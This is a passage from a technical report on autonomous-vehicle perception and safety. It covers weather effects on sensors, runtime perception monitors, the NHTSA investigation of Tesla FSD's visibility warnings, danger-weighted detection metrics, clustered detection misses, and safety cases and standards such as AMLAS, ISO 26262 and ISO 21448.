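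A car has to understand what traffic cones mean as well as detect them. Cones are hard to detect, as the earlier sensor comparisons showed. But even if the car detects every cone in a row, cones 10 meters apart leave gaps wide enough to drive through. A planner that only avoids obstacles may therefore enter a closed lane, as robotaxis have done. Perception has to join the cones into a boundary and replace the mapped lane with the one the cones mark.

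The stop arm on a school bus is a sign attached to a vehicle. It swings out only when children are getting on or off, and on many US roads it applies to traffic in both directions. A filter designed for fixed roadside signs could easily discard it, and a map can't record where it will appear. Robotaxis have passed stopped school buses, but that alone doesn't show that their perception systems missed the arm.

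A police officer or road worker can overrule both the traffic light and the map. A pedestrian detector may find the person, but the car must also work out whether they have authority, which driver they are signaling to and what the gesture means. Waving a car forward is a movement, so one frame may not be enough to recognize it. Zhao and colleagues' survey doesn't include school bus stop arms or hand signals among its tasks, and CULane, OpenLane-V2 and ATLAS don't score them.

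### Links to safer driving

The best evidence that recognizing lights and signs improves driving comes from simulation and recorded drives. Zhang and colleagues trained six end-to-end planners to locate and identify lights and signs as an extra task, and gave some of them lane connections as well. In a driving simulator, one planner's share of successful routes rose from 15.0% to 21.3% and another's from 35.0% to 39.6%, but both still failed most routes.

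Further tests suggest that the meaning of the lights and signs matters. On a benchmark based on recorded drives, one planner's score rose from 25.1 to 28.9 when it learned to locate and identify them, but only to 26.2 when it learned just their positions. With traffic lights but no signs, the score was 26.7. The score fell gradually when the researchers added missed and false detections. This is the most direct evidence here that fewer perception errors lead to better planning.

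These scores are still a poor measure of safety. On another benchmark of recorded drives, the best version scored 95.1, slightly above the human driver's 94.8, but this does not show that it drives more safely than a person. No known study links scores for lane detection, lane topology or traffic-light recognition to crash rates on real roads.

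## Glare, fog and darkness, and whether the car knows that it sees badly

Low sun, fog, heavy rain and darkness remove information from the sensor data before any neural network processes it. A car can often compensate by slowing down or handing control to a human driver, but only if it registers the problem in time. An ordinary object detector doesn't signal that visibility is poor. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the detector's output is the same as for an empty road.

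### What each sensor loses

A camera needs light and contrast. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel varies by about the square root of its average. This noise is 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight and 10% for one that collects 100 in the dark. An animal that reflects 5% less light than the road behind it therefore stands out in daylight, but in the dark the difference is half the size of the noise. Software can reduce the noise by averaging over neighboring pixels or lengthening the exposure, but a car at 50 km/h moves 28 centimeters during a 20-millisecond exposure, which blurs nearby objects.

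In October 2026, Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm, still an hour earlier than the midnight closing time at launch. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that the company is trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert argues that lidar would solve the problem because it supplies its own light. Lidar would help, but a kitten is a small target, and the short-range lidars on the TruckDrive truck would get four or five points from a kitten at 21 meters and about one at 40 meters.

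Low sun overexposes part of a camera image, and light scattered by the lens or a dirty windshield washes out the rest of the image. Pulsed lidar filters out most sunlight by color, but the remaining sunlight adds noise.

Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, but it weakens lidar more because the laser light crosses the fog twice. If visibility is 100 meters, about 5% of the light travels that far without being scattered, and the share left after R meters is e^(−3R/100). A pedestrian 50 meters away keeps 22% of the clear-air contrast in a camera image, while the lidar echo falls to 5% of its clear-air strength. Lidar echoes also weaken with the square of the distance. A lidar that can detect an object at 200 meters in clear air would therefore detect it only out to about 48 meters in this fog. The real range may be shorter because echoes from nearby droplets produce false points.

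Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog and dust barely affect them. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so they weaken the signal more. Rain falling at 25 millimeters an hour weakens a 77-gigahertz signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometer, so an echo from an object 100 meters away loses over a third of its power. Radar range depends only on the fourth root of power, so this loss shortens the range by about a tenth. A film of water or wet snow on the radar's cover can weaken the signal more than the rain in the air does.

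Snow also hides lane lines and curbs, and falling flakes create false points in lidar data. Dust behaves much like fog but can appear within a second or two, for example behind a truck on a dirt road. Dirt on a sensor blocks the same part of the view until the sensor is cleaned.

### Recognizing a stop sign in simulated bad weather

The pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed more people at night than by day, but a miss rate does not show how much later a car would react. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured this delay for a stop sign.

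The researchers simulated a car approaching the sign at 48 km/h and tested five general-purpose camera detectors in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects near the sign. They counted a run as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.6 meters of the sign, roughly the distance it needs for a comfortable stop on a dry road. The detectors passed easily in clear weather with nothing in the way. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun or darkness reduced performance most. The table shows five of the bad runs, the last from a second set of 1,056 more extreme scenarios.

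| Weather and light | Object hiding part of the sign | Confidence reaches 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Ambulance | 13.6 m |
| Night, heavy rain | Ambulance | 12.6 m |
| Cloudy day, heavy rain | Ambulance | 11–12 m |
| Night, cloud, some rain and fog | Ambulance | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, full cloud, extreme rain, fog | Tree | 19.6 m, then lost until about 8 m |

In these runs, the ambulance caused most of the delay in recognition, although the researchers attribute it to the combination of weather and obstruction. On a clear day, the ambulance delayed recognition to 13.6 meters, and bad weather reduced that distance by only one or two meters. At the required distance, average confidence was about 0.70 with the tree in extreme weather and close to zero with the ambulance in clear weather.

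A car that recognizes the sign at 13.6 meters, with a half-second delay and firm braking, still crosses the stop line at 33 km/h. Rain lengthens the stopping distance, but the researchers used the dry-road distance in every run. By their formula, the same car needs 51 meters to stop on slippery wet asphalt, so it would have to recognize the sign from about twice as far away.

Confidence also fluctuated. In the night run with heavy rain, it rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three meters later and then recovered. A planner that began to brake at the first peak might release the brakes when confidence fell.

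The exact distances probably do not apply to production cars, because the five detectors were trained on general photographs and a real car could start slowing well before average confidence reaches 0.75. A few drives with a real vehicle showed the same kind of degradation, but the researchers describe those tests as limited.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that checks, while the car drives, whether perception is still reliable. It improves safety only if the car adjusts its driving in response. For example, if the monitor detects that the car will recognize stop signs only from 12 meters away, the car can still stop for them on a dry road by driving no faster than 36 km/h.

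The simplest monitor uses the detector's own confidence scores, which must be well calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are real objects. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers may divide the network's raw outputs by a constant, fitted on separate recordings, before converting them to scores. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A constant that suits clear days may leave the scores poorly calibrated in fog.

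Calibration also covers only the boxes the detector reports. In the six-box example used earlier to explain average precision, the mean confidence is 0.69 and 67% of the boxes are correct, so the scores are almost perfectly calibrated on average. The detector still misses one of the five pedestrians, and because that person has no box, there is no low score to warn the car.

Another approach is to run several networks on the same image and measure how much they disagree. The NIST researchers used the standard deviation of their five networks' confidence scores. If one network detects a stop sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the others detect nothing, the standard deviation is 0.36, which is a clear sign of uncertainty. If all five detect nothing, the standard deviation is zero, whether the sign is absent or they have all missed it.

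This happened to some extent in one of the NIST simulations, which used clear weather and a stop sign with altered color, contrast and texture. Between 35 and 32 meters from the sign, the detectors' average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 and their disagreement shrank, even though the sign was there. All five detectors had been trained on the same set of photographs, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Running several networks also takes computing power that the car may need for other tasks.

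Comparing different sensors can catch mistakes that every camera network makes. If lidar detects a solid object 20 meters ahead and the camera detector reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which. Harmless mismatches are common, for example when only the camera finds a traffic cone, so a monitor that reacted to every mismatch would raise far too many alarms. In thick fog, both sensors can miss the same person, which produces no mismatch.

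Monitors for unfamiliar input use a network to turn each new image into a long list of numbers, and they raise an alarm if that list is far from anything typical of the training images. They can detect a dust storm even if nobody has labeled one. They fail on images that look ordinary but are hard to interpret, such as a dark street with a pedestrian in dark clothes, and they can raise alarms for harmless novelties such as an unusual building. False alarms limit how sensitive the monitors can be. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces that number but delays the real alarms.

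Sensor-health checks look for equipment faults, such as late frames, a misaligned camera or too few lidar returns from the road. A blurred patch that stays still while the scene moves is probably dirt on the lens. However, a clean, working camera facing the sun can pass all of these checks even when glare hides the car ahead.

### Correcting perception before the car acts

The car also needs a way to respond to an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, propose replacing each perception reading with a more cautious one. They tested the method in a simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. One network finds the vehicle ahead and another finds the lane. The software uses their output and a simulated depth camera to produce three readings: the gap to the vehicle ahead, the car's offset from the lane center, and its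 angle to the lane.

To learn how wrong these readings can be, the researchers first drove the simulated car for three hours through 20 kinds of weather on three lane layouts and saved about 5,000 readings with the true values. They then trained a Bayesian neural network to estimate the true values from the readings. Each weight in such a network is a probability distribution instead of a single number, so the network gives a slightly different answer each time the software draws new weights. Running it many times on one reading produces a set of situations that could have caused that reading. For example, a measured gap of 30 meters in fog might give a range of possible true gaps from 20 to 35 meters.

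The car then acts as if the riskiest situation in the set were the true one. Miao and colleagues define risk as the largest of three terms:

risk = max( 0.2 ÷ (π/2 − angle), 0.4 ÷ (half the lane width − offset), 0.4 ÷ (gap − car length) )

The terms grow as the car turns toward a right angle to the lane, or as it gets closer to the edge of the lane or the vehicle ahead. If the possible situations differ only in the gap to that vehicle, the car brakes as if the gap were 20 meters. The method considers only situations from which the car can still stay safe.

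Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under certain assumptions. The most important, which they call conformance, is that the true situation always lies in the learned set. Conformance held only 91.2% of the time on data not used to train the network, so the proof does not guarantee the safety of the system they built.

The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest situation is safe in all the less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking, since braking that is hard enough for a 20-meter gap is also hard enough for a 30-meter gap. The assumption is doubtful for steering, because if the set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge could take the car over the other.

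The researchers tested 54 scenarios, combining a left curve, a right curve and a straight road with six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car finished all 54 safely. With the learned perception, it finished only the nine clear-weather scenarios safely, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. With the correction, it finished those nine and 33 of the other 45 (73%) safely.

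| Steering method | Safe with perfect perception | Safe with learned perception | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Stanley | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Simple kinematic | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true situation had fallen outside the learned set every time. This is probably only part of the explanation. All three steering methods used the same perception networks and correction, yet nine of the failures happened with Pure Pursuit and none with the kinematic method. The steering method affects which situations the car gets into and how well it recovers from a bad reading. The paper also does not report how often the true situation fell outside the set in the 33 recovered scenarios, so this may have been common there too. Seven of the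 12 failures were on the left curve. Failures did not consistently increase as the weather got worse, as there was one in the second-worst setting and four in the third-worst.

The correction made the car only slightly more cautious. The recovered runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. This is a good result because a car could avoid crashes simply by stopping whenever it was unsure.

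The study cannot show how often perception fails in bad weather, because the researchers searched for five weather settings that made it fail. They also did not compare their method with simpler remedies, such as driving more slowly in fog or always keeping a longer gap. The method can correct only the readings it receives, which in the simulation cover one vehicle and a lane, so it would not help if the detector missed a pedestrian.

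### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system, so the driver is supposed to take over when the cameras can't see well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating whether FSD detects this and warns the driver in time.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on October 17, 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA learned of the crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

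On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

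Such a late warning is of little use, because an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly needs about 97 meters to stop from 100 km/h, a distance the car would cover in 3.5 seconds without braking.

Tesla introduced its system for detecting poor visibility when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but Tesla does not claim that it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

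According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term presumably means that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements. This could preserve detail that normal image processing discards, but it can't restore detail in saturated pixels. Little public evidence is available to assess the claim. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks the agency to withhold material from a presentation on the technique, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another Tesla response from that summer has no public version.

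On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether public statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate, including a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

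The most useful figures NHTSA has requested for judging the monitor are how often it correctly detected poor visibility, how often it missed it, and how often it raised a false alarm. Crash reports alone can't provide these figures, because a warning that prevents a crash leaves no report. The agency also wants to know what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility, since a less sensitive system may miss more real hazards.

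On the same day, the agency closed a separate 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests false braking had caused little harm in those cars, but does not show that missed hazards are rare.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including the one about the radar document, to September 23. There was no public sign of a recall or an end to the investigation by early December 2026.

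The documents indicate that in several real crashes, a camera-only system failed in poor visibility and its monitor gave the driver little or no useful warning. They do not show how common this is. Nobody has published how far FSD drives in fog, dust or glare, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

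### Are cameras enough?

One of the three main arguments for Tesla's choice to rely on cameras is cost. Radar and lidar add expenses for sensors, wiring, calibration and computing, which come to a large sum across millions of cars. A cheaper system could also prevent more crashes in total if it reaches far more cars, even if each car is somewhat less safe.

More camera data helps when the images contain information that the network has not yet learned to use, as with an unusual vehicle in good light, but it helps much less when the camera never captured the information. From a million recordings of saturated pixels, a network can learn that it should slow down, but not what is behind the glare. In one of the company posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, but it does not follow that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no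 matter how rare", as Tesla concludes.

The third argument is that sensors can give conflicting readings. Older radars, for example, can't easily distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or an overhead sign, because they measure angles poorly. If the car brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false detections of both, and if it brakes only when both do, it will miss any obstacle that either one misses. This is a real difficulty, but a trained fusion network can learn when to rely on which sensor, and high-resolution radar and lidar reduce the ambiguity.

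The main argument for adding sensors is that different sensors fail under different conditions. Suppose that in poor visibility a camera misses one hazard in 100 and radar misses one in 20. If these failures are independent, both sensors miss the same hazard only once in 2,000 cases. If radar misses half of the hazards that the camera misses, the rate is one in 200, only half the camera's own rate. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on how often it detects hazards that the first one misses. Radar should do well in glare and fog, because neither affects it much. Lidar should do well in glare and darkness but less well in fog.

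Musk has dismissed lidar and radar as a "crutch" and a "fool's errand", according to Lambert, but may have been less certain in private. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, reports that Musk once wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, and that he believed no satisfactory radar was available at the time. It also cites earlier accounts that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. These accounts are secondhand, and the engineers' warnings do not show how many crashes radar would have prevented.

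A comparison between Tesla and Waymo can't settle the dispute either, because the two companies also differ in their maps, software, operating areas and use of human supervision. A better test would be to put cameras, radar and lidar on the same cars, record drives in fog, glare and darkness, and count the hazards that the cameras missed but another sensor detected. Tests on a track could also measure the distance at which each combination of sensors detects a pedestrian in fog of known density. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar figures, including the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

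These tests would show whether extra sensors improve perception. Showing that they prevent crashes would require comparing two fleets that differ only in those sensors, as with Doppler. If the sensors halved crashes in poor visibility, the study would need about 70 such crashes to detect the difference reliably. The nine crashes in the NHTSA case are far too few, and all involve the camera-only system, so they can't be used to compare fleets with and without the extra sensors.

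## Testing perception and arguing that it is safe enough

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h toward a stopped truck whose rear bumper is 30 meters ahead. After a half-second delay, the planner brakes evenly, aiming to stop right at the bumper. If perception places the truck two meters too near, the car stops two meters short. If it places the truck two meters too far away, the car brakes too gently and hits the truck at about 14 km/h, unless a later frame corrects the error in time. A real planner leaves a safety margin, but placing the truck too far away uses up that margin.

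Intersection over union, a standard overlap score, is the same for these two errors. If the truck is 10 meters long, each misplaced box overlaps the real one by 8 meters and their union is 12 meters long, so the score is 0.67.

### Scores that weigh errors by danger

One way to weigh an error is by how hard it would make the car brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate this from the closing speed Δv, the distance R and the delay t. For an object moving at constant speed:

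braking needed = Δv² ÷ (2 × (R − Δv × t))

The score for a missed object is the hardest braking the car would need at any moment while the object stays undetected. Assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking, a car at 50 km/h that detects a stopped car only when it is 50 meters away can still avoid it by braking gently, at 2.1 m/s². At 10 meters it would need 16.5 m/s², which is more than its tires can deliver.

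The score for a false detection is the average braking multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom object in nuScenes lasted 19 seconds. The braking it would have caused never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the car would have lost 26 km/h in total.

Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error, so most of the errors that lower an average score are probably harmless. The exact share depends on the thresholds, and the collision check ignores lanes, so it can count a car that is safely in another lane as a threat.

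Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine the time left before a collision with the harm it would cause. Their criticality score for a missed object is 0.99 if the collision is one second away, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. They multiply this by a severity score, which for pedestrians depends on the car's speed and the person's age. In the underlying injury model, the risk of death at 50 km/h is about 3% for a 30-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. The most serious miss in a scene then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so a large number of easy detections can't mask it.

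*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a simpler rule, under which a missed object is critical if it is closer to the car than a calculated safe distance.

Testers can also measure directly how detection errors affect the planner. They run the same planner twice, once with the detector's objects and once with the human labels, and compare trajectories. This catches errors that no formula anticipated, but the result applies only to that planner, and a changed trajectory isn't necessarily more dangerous.

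### Rescoring nine detectors

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, tested nine detectors on nuScenes: four that use cameras, four that use lidar and one that uses both. Their safety score requires each predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car, with its near side no farther away than the object's real near side. The score does not penalize boxes for being too large or too close. The researchers average it with the nuScenes detection score (NDS) to get a combined score, NDS-USC.

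In an earlier simulator study by the same group, the collision rate had a correlation of 0.70 with mean average precision (mAP), 0.81 with NDS and 0.93 with NDS-USC. mAP therefore accounted for about half of the variation in collision rates, and NDS-USC for about 86%. This is good evidence that weighting errors by danger makes a detection score more informative, though only for simulated collisions.

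The new safety score changed how some detectors compared. PGD, a camera detector, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, did well on the standard scores but showed weaknesses on the safety score. Camera detectors as a group were penalized less than under standard scoring, because many of their errors are boxes that are too large or too near, which the safety score treats more leniently. As a result, a detector that drew every object too close would do well on the safety part of the score but make the car brake constantly.

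Liao and colleagues also changed how detectors learn. Their training measure, EC-IoU, is an overlap score that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car:

weight of a point = (distance to the object's center ÷ distance to the point)^α

For the truck in the example, with α = 2, the box that is too near scores 0.70 and the box that is too far scores 0.63. With α = 4, the scores are 0.74 and 0.59. Training rewards higher scores, so the network learns to place boxes on the near side when their position is uncertain.

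Six extra rounds of training with this measure raised NDS-USC from 64.2 to 65.4 for PGD and from 64.1 to 64.8 for PETR, another camera detector. These gains are small, but the training didn't reduce accuracy, as mAP rose slightly for PGD and NDS rose slightly for PETR. After the training, PETR was still more than 5 points ahead of PGD in mAP but slightly behind it in NDS-USC, so a developer's choice of detector would depend on which score they used.

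The researchers then added the measure to the training of SparseDrive, the end-to-end network from the Doppler comparison. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Training | Detection score (NDS) | Collision rate of planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4 | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.7 | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.5 | 0.078% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 30% while its standard detection score got slightly worse, which supports the idea that the type of error matters more than the average. But the underlying counts are small. The usual nuScenes test set has about 6,000 labeled frames, so if the rate counts one planned path per frame, the number of colliding paths fell from about seven to about five. The model only proposed these paths on recorded drives. The result also comes from a single model, so it may not hold for other end-to-end systems.

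Liao and colleagues estimate that adding roadside sensors could cut crashes at an intersection used by self-driving cars from 5.5 to 2.7 a year. They acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions, but one of these assumptions makes it nearly worthless as evidence. They convert detection scores into crashes by treating the random variation expected in yearly crash counts as if differences between detectors had caused it.

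### From recorded data to the road

Developers usually begin by running a new detector on recorded drives. These recordings contain real sensor noise and objects that people have labeled, and engineers can compare two versions of the software on the same frames. However, as in the Doppler experiments, a recording can't change in response to what the car does.

In a simulator, the car's actions change what happens next. The simulator generates artificial camera images, lidar points and radar echoes, the real perception software processes them, and the simulated car brakes or steers in response. Testers can simulate a child running into the road thousands of times without risk, and they know every object's exact position.

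A detector that works in simulation may still fail on a real street because simulated scenes can be unrealistically uniform. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency, which a Swedish research project built for use only in simulation. Apart from moving clouds, its simulated scenes contain almost no variation beyond what the developers script, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature.

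Simulation can also show that good perception isn't always enough to prevent a collision. In 25 test scenarios, SMIRK recognized the pedestrian in the first frame in which it was supposed to react, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these, the pedestrian was running toward the car from 20 meters away while the car drove at 58 km/h, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them.

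A perception error model lets developers test a planner in simulation without generating artificial sensor data. It takes the simulator's true list of objects and removes, shifts or relabels some of them to imitate a real detector's mistakes. The planner then drives using the altered list. Developers fit the model to a detector's errors on recorded data, ideally with separate error rates for different distances and degrees of occlusion. Altering a list takes far less computing than rendering images, so developers can run many more tests.

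Perception error models can show which errors a planner tolerates. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while the error model hid that vehicle some of the time. The car avoided more collisions as the share of frames in which it detected the vehicle rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. An error model can't reveal new kinds of perception failure, though, because it injects only errors that someone has already measured.

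On a closed course, testers use a real car, real sensors and a dummy whose position they know. These tests reveal delays that image tests cannot measure, such as the time brake pressure took to build up in Taylor's tests. But each run takes time, so a test program might cover only a few hundred runs in good weather. Developers who know the test procedure can also tune a car to pass it.

Supervised driving on public roads exposes the system to situations that nobody thought to script. A trained driver takes over when something goes wrong, but then nobody knows whether the car would have braked by itself. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator, but the answer then depends on how realistic the simulator is. Many perception errors also go unnoticed. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the sidewalk, nothing happens, and no one has labeled the scene to reveal the error.

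### Why missed frames come in runs

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) discusses whether a sensor that misses an object in one frame out of 60 has failed, and argues that a failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. A single missed frame rarely leads to one because tracking fills the gap, but in the stopping example, five missed frames in a row were enough to cause a 35 km/h impact.

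Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of missing any given five frames in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, which would make a mediocre detector look very safe.

Misses usually have a cause, however, and the cause lasts longer than one frame. Suppose that in one approach out of ten, a parked van partly hides the pedestrian and the detector misses 91% of frames. In the other nine approaches the view is clear and it misses 1%. The average is still 10%. But now the chance of five misses in a row is:

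0.1 × 0.91⁵ + 0.9 × 0.01⁵ = 0.062

That is one in 16, about 6,000 times as often as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. Darkness, glare, unusual clothing and a dirty lens can have the same effect. Running the detector more often hardly helps, because the extra frames show the same half-hidden person.

SMIRK's test results show this pattern even in its simple simulated world. The detector missed only 191 of about 135,000 pedestrian images, but 169 of those misses were among the 778 images in which the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame, a miss rate of 22%. The rate in all other images was less than 0.02%. If misses were independent, two or more would have occurred in five frames about once in 34,000 sequences within 80 meters. They occurred once in 470, about 70 times as often.

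Tracking can also lengthen a gap in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses. By the paper's calculation, five more misses then lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time, 14 in a row would happen once in 100 trillion times, compared with once in 37 for the parked van.

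A safety argument needs evidence about sequences of frames as well as single frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula that relates the two, and notes that the relationship can change with conditions such as rain. A formula fitted to clear weather could badly underestimate long gaps in detection during a storm.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case around a neural network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages, which cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

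Engineers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle and translate them into requirements for the network. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 meters, a false detection in fewer than 1% of frames, and a position within 1.2 meters of the true one. They then combine these into a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90, and say developers must show that this minimum satisfies all three requirements. That could be difficult, since an average can stay above 0.90 while misses cluster in the most dangerous frames.

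*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies all of AMLAS to a pedestrian detector. The system is meant for country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The table summarizes its argument.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m is acceptable | Hazard analysis and formal review by several organizations |
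| Data | The images cover the intended conditions | 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances |
| Training | The chosen network meets the requirement | 0.3% missed in the developers' own test |
| Verification | It also does so on images the developers never used | 3.2% missed in a test by separate engineers |
| Deployment | It works as part of the whole braking system | Braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, with 23 collisions avoided |

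The independent verification is the most valuable part of the case. The verification images show three human figures that don't appear in the earlier data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Developers who test only on familiar figures can't tell whether the network has learned to recognize people in general.

SMIRK passed, but the published results also show that its "safety cage" made it miss many more pedestrians. The cage is a second network that rejects anything too different from the training images, to keep the car from braking for things that aren't people. Testing confirmed the need for it when the detector alone mistook cones and other shapes for pedestrians. Within 80 meters, the cage cut false detections in the verification test from 330 to 23 but raised missed detections from 210 to 2,972. All of the additional misses were within 50 meters, and 92% of them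 were images of the construction worker, who presumably looked too different from the office workers and casually dressed people in the training images.

The overall miss rate stayed far below the required 7% limit. The cage also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, which can turn one error into a long run of misses. The car braked in all four system test scenarios that included the worker, so those tests alone would not have revealed the weakness.

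The requirement for sequences has a similar problem. It first allows the detector to fail in 1% of five-frame sequences, where failing means missing a pedestrian in more than one frame. The limit used in the results is 3%. The complete system failed in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the looser limit but not the original one, yet the paper concludes that all requirements are met.

The safety case is still useful because it sets out the claims, data and limits in enough detail for an outsider to find these problems, which a single accuracy figure would not allow. A company making the same case for a real car would have to add real images, other road users, darkness and bad weather, and set separate limits for groups such as children and road workers.

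Deployment would also need more evidence. For example, Paterson and colleagues note that compressing a network to fit the car's computer can make the network less accurate. They recommend repeating the verification tests on the actual hardware, then monitoring the network and its surroundings for as long as the car is in use. A runtime monitor like those described earlier could provide part of this evidence, if developers can show how often it misses a problem.

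### What the safety standards ask

Four standards cover different parts of a safety argument. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a software bug. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that these ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. If the combined risk is low enough, ordinary quality management is sufficient.

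ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, including hazards from foreseeable misuse by the driver. For example, a working camera and a bug-free network can still miss a person in dark clothes. Under the standard, developers should look for conditions that trigger such failures, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and test whether the system meets that limit. One possible limit is the risk posed by a competent human driver.

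Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that when ISO 26262 gives a component a low rating, developers sometimes wrongly skip the risk assessment required by ISO 21448. In their example, perception mistakes a nearby road for the highway, so the car offers the driver a hands-off driving feature meant only for highways. ISO 26262 requires only quality management for this hazard, because the driver is responsible for checking that the feature is suitable. ISO 21448 still requires a risk assessment, because the car could leave its lane and injure someone.

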